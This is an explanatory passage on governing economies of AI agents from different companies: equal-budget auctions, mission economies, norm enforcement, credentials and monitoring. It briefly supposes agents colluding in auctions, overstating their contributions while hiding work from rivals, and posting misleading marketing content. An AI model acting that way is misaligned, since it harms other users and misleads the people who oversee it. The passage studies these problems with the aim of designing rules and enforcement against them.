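When agents belong to many companies, there may be no obvious lead. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose markets in which agents spend a special currency on shared resources such as computing power and data. Each user's agent would receive the same budget, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. They want no user to prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own after the resources are auctioned.

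Suppose Ana and Ben each get 100 credits. Ana's agent buys computing time for 60, leaving her 40, and Ben's buys access to a dataset for 40, leaving him 60. The result passes Dworkin's test if neither would prefer the other's purchase and remaining credits to their own. The budget also limits exaggeration, since credits an agent spends on one request aren't available for the next.

Equal budgets don't guarantee equal results. Tomašev and colleagues note that more capable agents may bid more cleverly or get more out of what they buy, and they cite early studies in which better assistants negotiated better deals for their users. People without an agent would be left out. Bidders can also collude. If Ben's agent promises not to bid for computing time as long as the other agent doesn't bid for the dataset, each might pay only one credit. That wouldn't matter much if they were the only two users,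 but it would be unfair to others who paid full price for something else.

The same paper suggests *mission economies*, in which agents earn currency by contributing to a public goal, such as dealing with climate change or a pandemic. Paying them properly would require tracing credit back through every agent that helped, which is the same difficulty as with difference rewards but on a much larger scale. Anderson expects that agents trained on credit for their contributions would have reason to overstate them and hide their work from rivals. Critics of mission economies for people argue that they favour particular solutions, rely too much on top-down decisions and neglect side effects. Tomašev and colleagues accept that these problems could carry over to agents.

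A market can assign tasks without a central controller. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to work on each stage of a task and earn more if their work helps complete it. But someone still has to write the auction rules and decide what counts as help.

Enforcing rules among agents from different companies is harder. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), Bariach and Harry Law imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but the other ten keep fishing and return with a catch, which gives the ninety a reason to ignore the next warning. They argue that AI agents face the same temptation without a harbourmaster or fines. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), Ye and Steinhardt give the example of marketing agents that post misleading content because they compete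 for attention. They point out that human societies back up their norms with ways to detect violations. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes monitoring agents while they run, with written norms, rewards, sanctions and specific enforcement roles.

A sanction works only if the enforcer knows whom to punish. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) argues that the law must identify the agent that caused a harm, and the person or company behind it, before it can decide who pays. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tamper-evident digital credentials that a regulator could revoke, and perhaps a ban on dealing with unregistered agents. They would also require some users to prove they are real and unique people, so that one person couldn't collect budgets under a thousand identities. Other AI agents would do much of the monitoring, since people couldn't keep up with the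 number of transactions.

Platforms could introduce many of these rules soonest, just as Paliskara's ordering system could refuse an order. But a platform that earns a fee on every transaction, like an exchange that profits from the race for speed, may not want rules that reduce trading. A government can consider wider interests, but agents can move to a platform in another country. Tomašev and colleagues add that no single party controls how closely an agent economy connects to the human one, so changing that would itself take collective action. A platform that requires identity checks may lose customers to rivals that don't, even if every platform would prefer a market in which all of them checked.
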